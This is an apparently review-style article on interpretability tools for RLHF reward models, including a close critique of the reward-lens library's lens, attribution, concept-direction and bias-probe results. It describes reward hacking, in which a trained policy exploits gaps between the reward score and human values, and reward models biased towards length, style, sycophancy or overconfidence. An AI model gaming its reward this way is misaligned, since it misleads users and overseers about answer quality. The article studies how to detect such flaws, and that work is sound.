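# Interpretability tools for reward models in preference-based training

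## What a reward model computes and what can be inspected

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring the answer's quality. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judges. They collect human judgments on pairs of answers, fit the reward model to those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best-known form of preference-based training. Its weakness is that the score can differ from what people value. Where it does, training pushes the language model towards the score, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Interpretability researchers study what inside the reward model produces the score, hoping to find these differences before a language model learns to exploit them.

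### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes two common datasets of rated answers. In HelpSteer, 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers, and in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 did. Converting such ratings into pairs loses information, because two answers rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two rated 2 and 3. Human judgments are also noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for accuracy on some older preference sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another.

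A pair records which answer is better, but the later training needs a number for each answer on its own. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns a score r to every answer and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the network assigns A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the network's probability that the judge chooses A is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the judge's choice. This loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, if the judge chose A, and −ln 0.18, or 1.70, if the judge chose B. The correction is also larger if the judge chose B, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference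 has a magnitude of 0.82, compared with 0.18 if the judge chose A.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 2.0 is neither good nor bad on its own. The formula also assumes that all answers can be placed on a single scale. The slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* list several reasons to doubt that assumption: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, are sometimes cyclic, and have many dimensions that the fit reduces to one number. Inspection has to recover which dimensions that number reflects and how much weight each one has.

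Once the reward model is ready, the language model under training (the policy) writes answers to a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The scores can also be used without further training, as in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

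### Inside the network

Most reward models begin as a copy of a language model, so they are transformers. The network splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an openly downloadable reward model with about 8 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

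Each layer has two sublayers. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. An MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes the vector at each position separately. Both take the current vector as input and add their output to it, so that the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After L layers it equals

h = h_embed + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ), summed over the layers ℓ,

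where h_embed is the initial vector for the token. A final normalisation rescales this sum to a standard size, and a last component, the head, converts it into the output. In models of this type attention reaches only backwards in the text. The last token is therefore the one position whose vector can draw on the whole prompt and the whole answer, and the reward head takes its input there.

A chat model and a scalar reward model differ structurally only in the head. The head of a chat model is a matrix, W_U, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the hidden state gives that token's logit, and the logits together determine the probabilities for the next token. The reward head consists of a single row, the vector w_r, and usually a constant b_r:

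r = w_r · h + b_r.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 entries, the unembedding matrix W_U holds about 205 million numbers, while the reward head's weight vector w_r holds 4,096. Nadaf (2026) argues in *reward-lens* that this makes reward models easier to study than chat models in some respects, because the target is a single number and the model already fixes the axis along which to measure it.

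The vector w_r is the reward direction. For example, if the normalised hidden state is (2, 1, 4), w_r is (1, −0.5, 0), and the constant is zero, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. Raising the first entry by one raises the score by one. Raising the third entry from 4 to 40 does not change the score, because its weight is zero. A hidden state can therefore contain much information about an answer that has no effect on the answer's score. For a preference pair, the constant cancels, and the difference r_A − r_B is w_r · (h_A − h_B).

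Because the residual stream has the same length at every layer, researchers can apply the head to intermediate layers as well as the final one. The writer nostalgebraist introduced this idea for language models in 2020 as the logit lens. The method multiplies the hidden state from an intermediate layer by W_U and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Comparing these lists across layers shows how the prediction develops. A reward model has no W_U, so tools that assume one fail on it. Substituting w_r gives the corresponding method for reward models, the reward lens.

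### Four kinds of head

All of this presupposes that the model has a w_r, and many reward models in current use do not.

A single scalar head is still the standard design for reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) compared over 100 reward models, and an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, came first with an average score of 84.1%. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) used that model's scores as one of the training signals for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

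ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues built on Llama 3 8B, splits the score into named parts. Its head has 19 outputs, one per objective. Five come from HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset about code. One is a safety rating, and the other three are general scores from other datasets. Wang and colleagues froze the body of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted the 19 outputs to absolute ratings by linear regression.

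A separate small network, the gate, then decides how much each objective counts. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and its output is a set of 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid, since safety should count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. Before the weighting, each objective also loses a multiple of the verbosity score:

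r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose, and R = Σ g_i(x) · r′_i,

where g_i(x) is the gate's weight for objective i on prompt x. They chose each λ_i so that the corrected objective no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The gate was the only part that they trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

For any one prompt the gate weights are constants, so the score is again a dot product with a single vector, a weighted sum of the 19 output directions. These weights change with the prompt, and ArmoRM therefore has no single reward direction for all prompts. Nadaf approximates one with the plain average of the 19 directions, which leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction. The output labels should also be read with care. The "honesty" output is the linear combination that best predicted GPT-4's honesty ratings from features the network had learned for a different purpose,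 and before the correction most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. The separate outputs are still useful. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of them to generate training preferences, then tests the resulting models on objectives absent from training.

A generative judge is a language model that keeps its vocabulary matrix instead of using a reward head, and it gives its verdict as text. Lambert reproduces the instructions for an early and influential version, which has to compare two answers, explain its assessment, disregard the answers' order and length, and end with a code for A, B or a tie. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists recent text models such as Rubric-RM and RationaleRM as generative, and Athena-PRM, a model for multimodal reasoning, as one that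 returns only a number. Lambert finds that generative judges tend to trail conventional reward models on benchmarks. Figures from Malik and colleagues suggest that the gap was small by mid-2025. The best judge in their table reached 82.1%, though it had 72 billion parameters and the leading model had 8 billion.

In much of the work from 2026, the judge marks an answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The usual arrangement, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it, combines the marks for the individual criteria into a single scalar reward. The rubric still provides a record of the separate marks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) therefore overstates the contrast when it argues that scalar rewards are structurally inadequate because they collapse several dimensions of quality into one number, whereas rubrics keep the dimensions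 apart.

A judge's written reasoning may not accurately explain its score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge was rewarded during training for correctly formatted output and for scores that matched the median of several frontier models. Its free-form reasoning received no supervision, so nothing in the training rewarded it for faithfully describing how the judge reached the score. The judge's computation is also harder to follow than a scalar model's, because it takes one pass through the network for every token of the verdict, while a scalar model needs a single pass.

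Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The resulting model nevertheless defines a score, its implicit reward, which Lambert and colleagues write as

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to answer y on prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the model before training, and β is a constant. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. With β = 0.1, if training raised the log probability of answer A from −55 to −50 and lowered that of answer B from −58 to −60, their scores without the Z(x) term are +0.5 and −0.2. The difference of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.67 that A is the better answer. The score is a sum over every token of the answer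 in two networks, so there is no single final state and no fixed vector to project it onto.

DPO is often used to train language models but less often to score responses. Malik and colleagues compared their own PPO runs against a DPO version of the language model Tulu 3 8B. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eleven existing reward models, only one of which was trained with DPO.

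### What accuracy leaves open

Developers mostly compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs. RewardBench was the first benchmark to do this. Its core has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer: 358 from ordinary chat, 456 from chat with trick questions and near-miss answers, 740 on safety, and 1,431 on reasoning, where the rejected answer may be buggy code. A model is correct on a pair if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing is right half the time. ArmoRM reached a combined score of 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose backbone it uses.

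Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. Researchers still use the benchmark to evaluate judges as well as scalar models, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

Accuracy records only which response in each pair scored higher. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 9, and accuracy does not measure why the response won. If the correct answer is also longer and more polished, a model that scores length or polish will prefer it, just as a model that scores correctness will. Benchmark designers try to control for this. RewardBench includes pairs that differ by a small, verifiable fault. RM-Bench, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), tests for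 sensitivity to subtle changes of content and for robustness to style. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones. These controls rule out only some explanations of a high score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2, and still found biases of length and style, among others.

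Accuracy is also an inconsistent predictor of training results. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models and their results in best-of-N sampling. The correlation was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for PPO training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some top scorers helped little because they derived from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier reported that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with RLHF results among the top models. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

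### Reading, changing and varying

To find out which properties of an answer earned its score, researchers have three sorts of evidence at their disposal.

Researchers can read activations by running the model on ordinary text, recording its hidden states and looking for information in them. Wang, Huo and colleagues did this with probes. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier on its final hidden state to recognise each of six qualities, with about 1,000 test answers per quality. On the easier version of the test, a probe on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B separated harmful from harmless answers with 90.9% accuracy and helpful from unhelpful ones with 71.1%. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the head uses it. In the example with three entries, a probe could recover the third entry perfectly even though its weight in w_r is zero. Projecting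 the hidden state onto w_r is also a way to read activations, and it comes closer to the score because it measures only what lies along the reward direction.

Researchers can also alter part of a hidden state while the model is running and measure how much the score changes. In activation patching, the replacement values come from a run on another input, often the other answer in the preference pair. Fein and colleagues instead removed the component of the final hidden state along a chosen direction, which they call nulling. Unlike probes, these interventions support causal claims, but they can also mislead. The network may never produce the altered state in normal operation. Other components may also compensate for the change, so that a part that affects the score appears to have no role.

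The remaining option is to edit one property of the answer, score it again and compare the two scores. This requires no access to the weights, so it works for a commercial judge behind an API and for the implicit reward of a DPO model as well as for a scalar head. It shows whether the score responds to the edit, but not where in the network that response arises. Changing only one property is difficult, since a longer version of an answer nearly always differs in wording and content too. Single-token answers avoid this problem because researchers can score every token in the vocabulary instead of choosing edits.

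## reward-lens: following the score through the layers

Projecting hidden states onto the reward direction w_r takes the least computation of any way to connect a reward model's internals to its score. Nadaf built the reward-lens library, which appeared in April 2026, around this operation. For each preference pair, the library runs the model once on each answer, stores the hidden state at the last token after every layer, and measures how far each state lies along w_r. This takes about five seconds per pair for a model with 8 billion parameters on a single GPU. The library also has tools for activation patching, which takes about 30 minutes per pair, and for training sparse autoencoders, which takes 8 to 24 hours per layer.

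### The score as a sum

In a model with 32 layers, the final hidden state is the sum of the initial token vector and the outputs of 64 sublayers. The dot product of w_r with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. Leaving the final normalisation aside for the moment, the score therefore splits into one term per sublayer, plus a term for the initial vector and the constant:

r = w_r · h_embed + Σ (w_r · attn_ℓ + w_r · mlp_ℓ) + b_r.

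Each term is a single number in the units of the score. For example, w_r · mlp_31 is the amount that the last layer's MLP adds directly along the reward direction (layers are numbered from 0). This amount is the MLP's component attribution. For a preference pair, the library subtracts the dispreferred answer's terms from the preferred answer's, and b_r cancels. The initial vector also cancels if both answers end in the same token, as they do when the chat format closes every answer with an end marker.

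An attribution covers only what a sublayer writes directly along w_r. Suppose an attention sublayer in layer 10 detects a factual error and records it in a direction perpendicular to w_r, and an MLP in layer 30 reads that record and lowers the score. The whole attribution goes to the MLP, although the score would not have fallen without the attention sublayer.

The reward lens adds up the same terms but stops at an intermediate layer. For a preference pair, the lens difference at layer ℓ is

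Δ_ℓ = w_r · (h_preferred,ℓ − h_dispreferred,ℓ),

which is the running total of the attributions up to that layer. Nadaf condenses the resulting curve into one number, the crystallisation depth. It is the first layer at which Δ_ℓ has the same sign as the final difference and at least half its size, expressed as a fraction of the network's depth. Pairs with a final difference near zero have no crystallisation depth. Since only the first crossing counts, a curve that reaches the halfway mark early and then falls back still receives a low depth.

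### A pair worked by hand

In a toy network with three layers, each hidden state has two entries, and each layer adds one vector, the combined output of its attention and MLP. The vector w_r is (1, 0), so only the first entry counts towards the score. The hidden state starts at (0, 1) for both answers. For the preferred answer A, the three layers add (2, 1), (5, −1) and (7, 1). For the dispreferred answer B, they add (1, 0), (0, 6) and (−2, 0).

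The attributions are the first entries of these vectors, which are 2, 5 and 7 for A and 1, 0 and −2 for B. Subtracting B's from A's gives 1, 5 and 9. The lens curve is the running total of these differences, which is 1, 6, 15. Half of 15 is 7.5, which the curve first exceeds at layer 3, so the crystallisation depth is 3/3, or 1.

### What the final normalisation changes

A real transformer normalises the final state before the head reads it. Llama models, on which both of Nadaf's test models are based, divide the state by its size, measured as the root mean square of its entries, and then multiply each entry by a learned gain. The exact score is

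r = w_r · (γ ⊙ h) / s(h) + b_r,

where s(h) is the size, γ is the vector of gains, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gains are harmless, because multiplying them into w_r once gives an equivalent head. The division is the difficulty. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain, it is nonlinear, so the network has to carry it out afresh on every input, and no fixed adjustment of the neighbouring weights can replace it.

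In the toy pair, with all gains equal to 1, the final states are (14, 2) and (−1, 7), and their sizes are 10 and 5. The scores are 14/10 = 1.4 and −1/5 = −0.2, a difference of 1.6, whereas the unnormalised lens ends at 15. The two figures differ by more than a change of units, because each answer's score is divided by that answer's own size.

The *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* documentation page, from the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, describes two conventions that language-model researchers use for normalisation. For a lens, the user applies the final normalisation to each intermediate state before projecting it, so each state is divided by its own size. For attribution, the user divides every component by the size of the complete state, as stored from the original run. The table applies both conventions to the toy pair.

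| After layer | State for A | State for B | Difference, no normalisation | Difference, each state divided by its own size | Difference, each state divided by its answer's final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (7, 1) | (1, 7) | 6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (14, 2) | (−1, 7) | 15 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With each state divided by its own size, the difference passes the halfway mark of 0.8 at layer 2, a depth of 0.67. The other two columns give a depth of 1, so in this example handling the normalisation differently changes the crystallisation depth by a third of the network.

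Nadaf's lens omits the normalisation at intermediate layers. Nadaf writes that the reported depths are insensitive to this choice, but gives no figures, and argues that the omission affects only absolute magnitudes, which the analysis never compares across layers. But crystallisation depth does compare them, because it measures the difference at one layer against half the difference at the last. Computing the depths with and without the normalisation for the same pairs would show whether the choice matters, and at five seconds per pair it would take little time.

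The published formulas for component attribution contain no normalisation, yet Nadaf says the library's tests require the terms plus b_r to match the model's own score to floating-point precision. For a Llama model, these cannot both be true. In the toy example, the terms for answer A add up to 14, but its score is 1.4. Perhaps the code divides each term by the final size and the formulas leave that step out. Or the test may compare the sum with the unnormalised projection, in which case it would pass by algebra alone and would not check the attributions against the score. The attributions would also lie along a slightly wrong direction unless the code multiplies the gains γ into w_r, which Nadaf describes as the row of weights in the head.

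Even with the correct divisor, an attribution differs from the effect of removing the sublayer, because removal also changes the size of the state. Without layer 3's output, answer A in the toy example ends at (7, 1) and still scores 7/5 = 1.4, but the layer's attribution is 7/10 = 0.7. Baroni and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The attributions of its attention heads differed from the true direct effects by 49% of the effects' average magnitude, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error was zero in a version that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. These figures are for next-token predictions in a small model, and the error in an 8-billion-parameter reward model could be larger or smaller.

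### Late preferences in Skywork, scattered ones in ArmoRM

Nadaf applied the lens to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has a single scalar head, and to ArmoRM, which has 19 objectives. Each model scored about 695 pairs from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. Researchers differ in which pairs they group under these labels. For example, in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) count all the chat and reasoning subsets of RewardBench as tests of helpfulness. The answers in a "correctness" pair can also differ in length or tone, so the depth measured for correctness may reflect those differences too.

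| Group of pairs | Skywork: depth (mean ± SD) | Skywork: mean size of final difference | ArmoRM: depth (mean ± SD) | ArmoRM: mean size of final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

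In Skywork, the difference reaches half its final size only around layer 29 of 32. Nadaf considers this consistent with a single mechanism that assembles the preference near the output.

The missing normalisation could explain part of the result. The residual stream usually grows as it passes through the network, so later layers count for more in an unnormalised lens. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023) measured growth of about 4.5% per layer over most of GPT-2 XL, which doubles the size of a state roughly every 16 layers. If the normalised difference between two answers reached its final value after the first layer of a 32-layer reward model and stayed there, growth at that rate would still put the unnormalised crystallisation depth at about 0.5. Growth alone would have to be about 24% per layer to produce a depth of 0.90. GPT-2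 XL's rate is therefore too low to account for Skywork's late depths, but Nadaf does not report Skywork's own rate, which could be quite different.

ArmoRM's depths are lower and vary far more from pair to pair. Nadaf reads the spread as a sign of the gated, multi-objective head. A more mundane explanation is that the lens measures ArmoRM along the wrong direction, since it projects onto the plain average of the 19 objective vectors, while the model weights the objectives differently for each prompt.

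Averaging the objectives can reverse the model's ranking of two answers. Suppose answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and answer B scores 4 and 2. The averages are 2.5 for A and 3 for B, which favors B. But if the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 on this prompt, A scores 3.4 and B scores 2.4, so the model prefers A. The lens curve would end up favoring the wrong answer, and its halfway point would reflect a preference the model does not have. Nadaf knowingly accepts the average as an approximation for aggregate analyses. It would be useful to know how often the average reverses ArmoRM's ranking on the 695 pairs.

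The results hint that noise contributes to the measured depths. ArmoRM's mean depth and the size of its final difference rank the four groups in the same order, from highest to lowest: safety, helpfulness, verbosity, correctness. A small final difference sets a low threshold, which a random fluctuation in an early layer can cross, and the first-crossing rule then records an early depth. Four groups are too few to prove this, but correctness, which has by far the smallest difference, also has the lowest mean depth and the widest spread. Skywork's depths show no such order.

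ArmoRM has an exact direction for each pair, because both answers share a prompt, and for any one prompt the gated score is a dot product with a single vector. The library already supplies the 19 objective vectors needed to build that vector. If it replaced the average, any remaining spread would be much better evidence about the architecture.

Nadaf also compared the shapes of the two models' lens curves, using one pair each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. Such values are easy to get, because two curves that climb from near zero to a final value correlate strongly even if they rise at different depths. For example, if x is the fraction of the network's depth, the curves x and x⁶ reach half their final values at depths of 0.50 and 0.89, but their correlation is still 0.78. Nadaf presents the comparison as a reason to study more models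 and claims no general result.

### Which sublayers write the score

For each pair, Nadaf ranked the model's components by the size of their attributed contribution and counted how often each one reached the top ten. The last layer's MLP did so in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every group tested (helpfulness, safety and correctness) in both models. With a random ranking, a given component would do so in about 31 of 200 pairs. In Skywork, the second-to-last layer's MLP reached the top ten nearly as often, in 195 to 197 pairs. On one helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of score.

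Nadaf concludes that, by this measure, the reward signal in both models is located in the last three MLPs, but this fits Skywork better than ArmoRM. On ArmoRM's safety pairs, the second most frequent component was the MLP of layer 12, in 139 of 200 pairs, followed by the attention sublayer of layer 30, in 101. Layer 12 is well before the middle of the network, and the averaged direction makes it hard to know whether that layer's contribution affects ArmoRM's real score.

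Late sublayers may also rank high only because they write larger vectors. A component can also rank high in attribution without being necessary. When Nadaf patched the components of the same Skywork pair, early layers had the largest effects and the last MLPs had almost none. The attributions show where the score is written out, which may not be where the model computes which answer is better.

Nadaf then compared the top-ten lists across the four groups of pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Skywork's values ran from 0.82 to 1.00, so any two of its lists shared nine or all ten components. ArmoRM's ran from 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared components. Nadaf interprets this to mean that the scalar model uses one set of components for all purposes, while the multi-objective model uses more specialised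 sets.

Lists of sublayers are too coarse to establish that Skywork judges safety and helpfulness by the same computation, since a single MLP contains thousands of neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on helpfulness judgments, harmlessness judgments or both, and identified the neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data. Nearly half of these neurons were the same for both objectives. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the models trained for harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Two objectives can therefore share many neurons without relying on all the same ones, which a top-ten list of sublayers would not show.

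### Concept directions and a slope that algebra predicts

The library can also test whether a named property, such as confidence or formality, lies along the reward direction w_r. The user supplies pairs of texts on the same prompt, one with more of the property and one with less. The library subtracts their hidden states, by default at the final layer, averages the differences over the pairs, and scales the average to length one to get a concept direction v. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between v and w_r, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

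Nadaf also includes a causal test, in which the library adds αv to the last token's hidden state for six values of α from −2 to 2, records the change in score each time, and fits a line whose slope is the "causal slope". The table's two ratio columns are calculated from Nadaf's figures and do not appear in the original.

| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | Skywork: slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope | ArmoRM: slope ÷ cosine |
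|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

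For Skywork, all six ratios fall between 2.82 and 2.95. Algebra predicts a nearly constant ratio. If the vector enters just before a linear head, the score changes by

w_r · (h + αv) − w_r · h = α (w_r · v) = α × |w_r| × cosine,

where |w_r| is the length of w_r. The slope is then the cosine multiplied by a constant, and measuring it yields almost nothing that the cosine had not already supplied. The remaining scatter of a few per cent could come from the final normalisation or from the 16-bit arithmetic that Nadaf used.

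A linear head produces a straight line for any added vector, even a random one, and the normalisation hardly bends the line as long as the vector is small compared with the hidden state. The straight lines in Skywork therefore do not establish that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, although Nadaf regards them as a strong signal that it does. The test would be informative at an earlier layer, where the remaining sublayers could amplify the added vector, cancel it or leave it unchanged, and the slope could differ from the value predicted from the cosine.

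ArmoRM's ratios vary by more than a factor of two, from 0.046 to 0.102. This would be expected if the cosine refers to the averaged direction and the slope to the weighted mixture that ArmoRM uses. The slope and cosine have the same sign for all six concepts, so the average is still useful for the sign of an effect, but it is a poor guide to the size.

Skywork's cosines with w_r, which range from 0.245 to 0.340, are far above chance, since a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016. Their meaning is less clear. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so one would expect a model that rewards confidence to penalise hedging, but both directions align positively with w_r, confidence at 0.261 and hedging at 0.245.

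The most likely reason is that the six directions share a component that has little to do with the properties they are named after. If the texts chosen to illustrate each property are also, say, better developed than the texts they are paired with, averaging the differences preserves that advantage in every direction. In a related result that supports this explanation, Nadaf computed difference vectors for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in Skywork and found pairwise cosines from 0.53 to 0.92. The preferred answer is the positive example in each case, so anything that generally distinguishes preferred answers enters all four vectors. Subtracting the shared component before measuring the alignment would show how much of the alignment is specific to each concept.

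### Bias probes with one to three pairs

The library's hacking detector works on the text alone. It scores two versions of an answer that are meant to have the same content, one neutral and one with a suspect property such as greater length or an authoritative tone. For each property it reports Cohen's d, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value means the model scores the version with the suspect property higher on average.

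| Property | Pairs | Skywork: d | ArmoRM: d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
| Repetition | 1 | infinite | infinite |

With so few pairs, d depends mostly on how similar the differences are. Differences of −0.10 and −0.12, which are tiny for Skywork's range of scores, give a d of about −7.8, while differences of −4 and −8 give only −2.1. Repetition had only one pair, so there was no spread and calculating d meant dividing by zero.

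Nadaf highlights that Skywork penalised confidence and formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both. A t-test, which Nadaf does not report, gives p-values of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the two confidence results, depending on how the library computes the standard deviation. These p-values are too high to establish whether either model rewards or penalises confidence, or that the two models treat it in opposite ways.

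The probes also disagree with the concept directions. In Skywork, adding the confidence direction raised the score, but the more confident answers in the probes scored lower. Verbosity and length conflict in the same way, as do agreement and sycophancy. Nadaf proposes that the last conflict arises because Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That is possible, but it would not explain the conflicts over confidence and length, and small samples could explain all three. Under its example code for the same Skywork model, the library's package page shows a length bias of +0.34 per 100 tokens, marked as significant. This is presumably meant to illustrate the output format, but the measured bias was negative.

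Larger studies give a different impression of the field. Fein and colleagues found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, all of which Skywork appeared to penalise in Nadaf's probes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) offers a more robust way to make such measurements. It uses a language model to rewrite answers, changing an attribute such as sentiment or complexity, and estimates the attribute's causal effect on the score while allowing for imperfect rewrites.

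Another detector in the library looks for correlations among six kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, sabotage and sycophancy. It returned systemic-risk scores of 1.00 for Skywork and 0.60 for ArmoRM. It also relies on only one to three pairs per behaviour, and two data points always give a correlation of +1 or −1 unless one variable has the same value at both. Nadaf places no weight on the absolute values, describes the bias results as only directional, and recommends at least 30 pairs per property, with bootstrap confidence intervals, for any reliable claim about reward hacking.

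## Testing attribution against patching in two reward models

The last MLPs have the largest attributions in Skywork, but an attribution measures only what a sublayer writes along w_r, not how much the score would change if the sublayer had written something else. Nadaf therefore swapped the output of one sublayer at a time, measured the change in the score, and compared the ranking of sublayers by this change with their ranking by attribution. The two rankings disagreed, and Nadaf presents this negative result as the main empirical finding of the work on reward-lens.

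### Swapping one component between two answers

Activation patching compares two runs of the same network on different inputs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the common version for language models, with a clean prompt that the model handles correctly and a corrupted variant. The researcher stores activations from the clean run, repeats the corrupted run with some of those activations substituted in, and measures how much of the correct behaviour returns.

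A preference pair already supplies the two inputs. One example on the library's package page has the prompt "What is 2+2?", the preferred answer "2+2 equals 4." and the dispreferred answer "2+2 equals 5." To patch the MLP of layer 12, the library works through four steps:

1. It runs the reward model on the preferred answer and records the score.
2. It runs the model on the dispreferred answer and stores what the layer 12 MLP writes at every token.
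3. It runs the preferred answer again. At layer 12 a hook, a small function attached to that part of the network, discards the MLP's output and inserts the stored one.
4. The later layers compute from the altered residual stream, and the library subtracts the new score from the original one.

The library then repeats steps 3 and 4 for each of the other 63 sublayers. It can also divide each effect by the original difference between the two answers, so that a value of 1 means swapping that component removed the whole preference.

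These steps describe noising, the default mode, which puts a component's output from the dispreferred answer into the run on the preferred one. A large effect means that the high score depends on the component's original output, so noising measures necessity. Denoising does the reverse, putting a component's output from the preferred answer into the run on the dispreferred one. If the score rises, that output alone is enough to raise it, so denoising measures sufficiency. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance if another component carries the same information. The third mode, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros and requires no second answer.

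The choice of the second input determines what a patch can reveal. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* makes this point about corrupted prompts, which in effect define the task being studied. Its multiple-choice experiments change either the correct option's symbol or its content, so that each can be studied separately. Patching between "4" and "5" tests how the reward model handles a sum. The answers in a typical RewardBench pair differ in wording, length, tone and substance, so the effect of a patch could come from any of these.

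### Six correlations from single pairs

Nadaf took the first pair in each of the helpfulness, correctness and safety groups and patched all 64 sublayers in noising mode. Nadaf then compared the size of each sublayer's attribution with the size of its patch effect, using Spearman's rank correlation. This coefficient is 1 if both measures put the 64 sublayers in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

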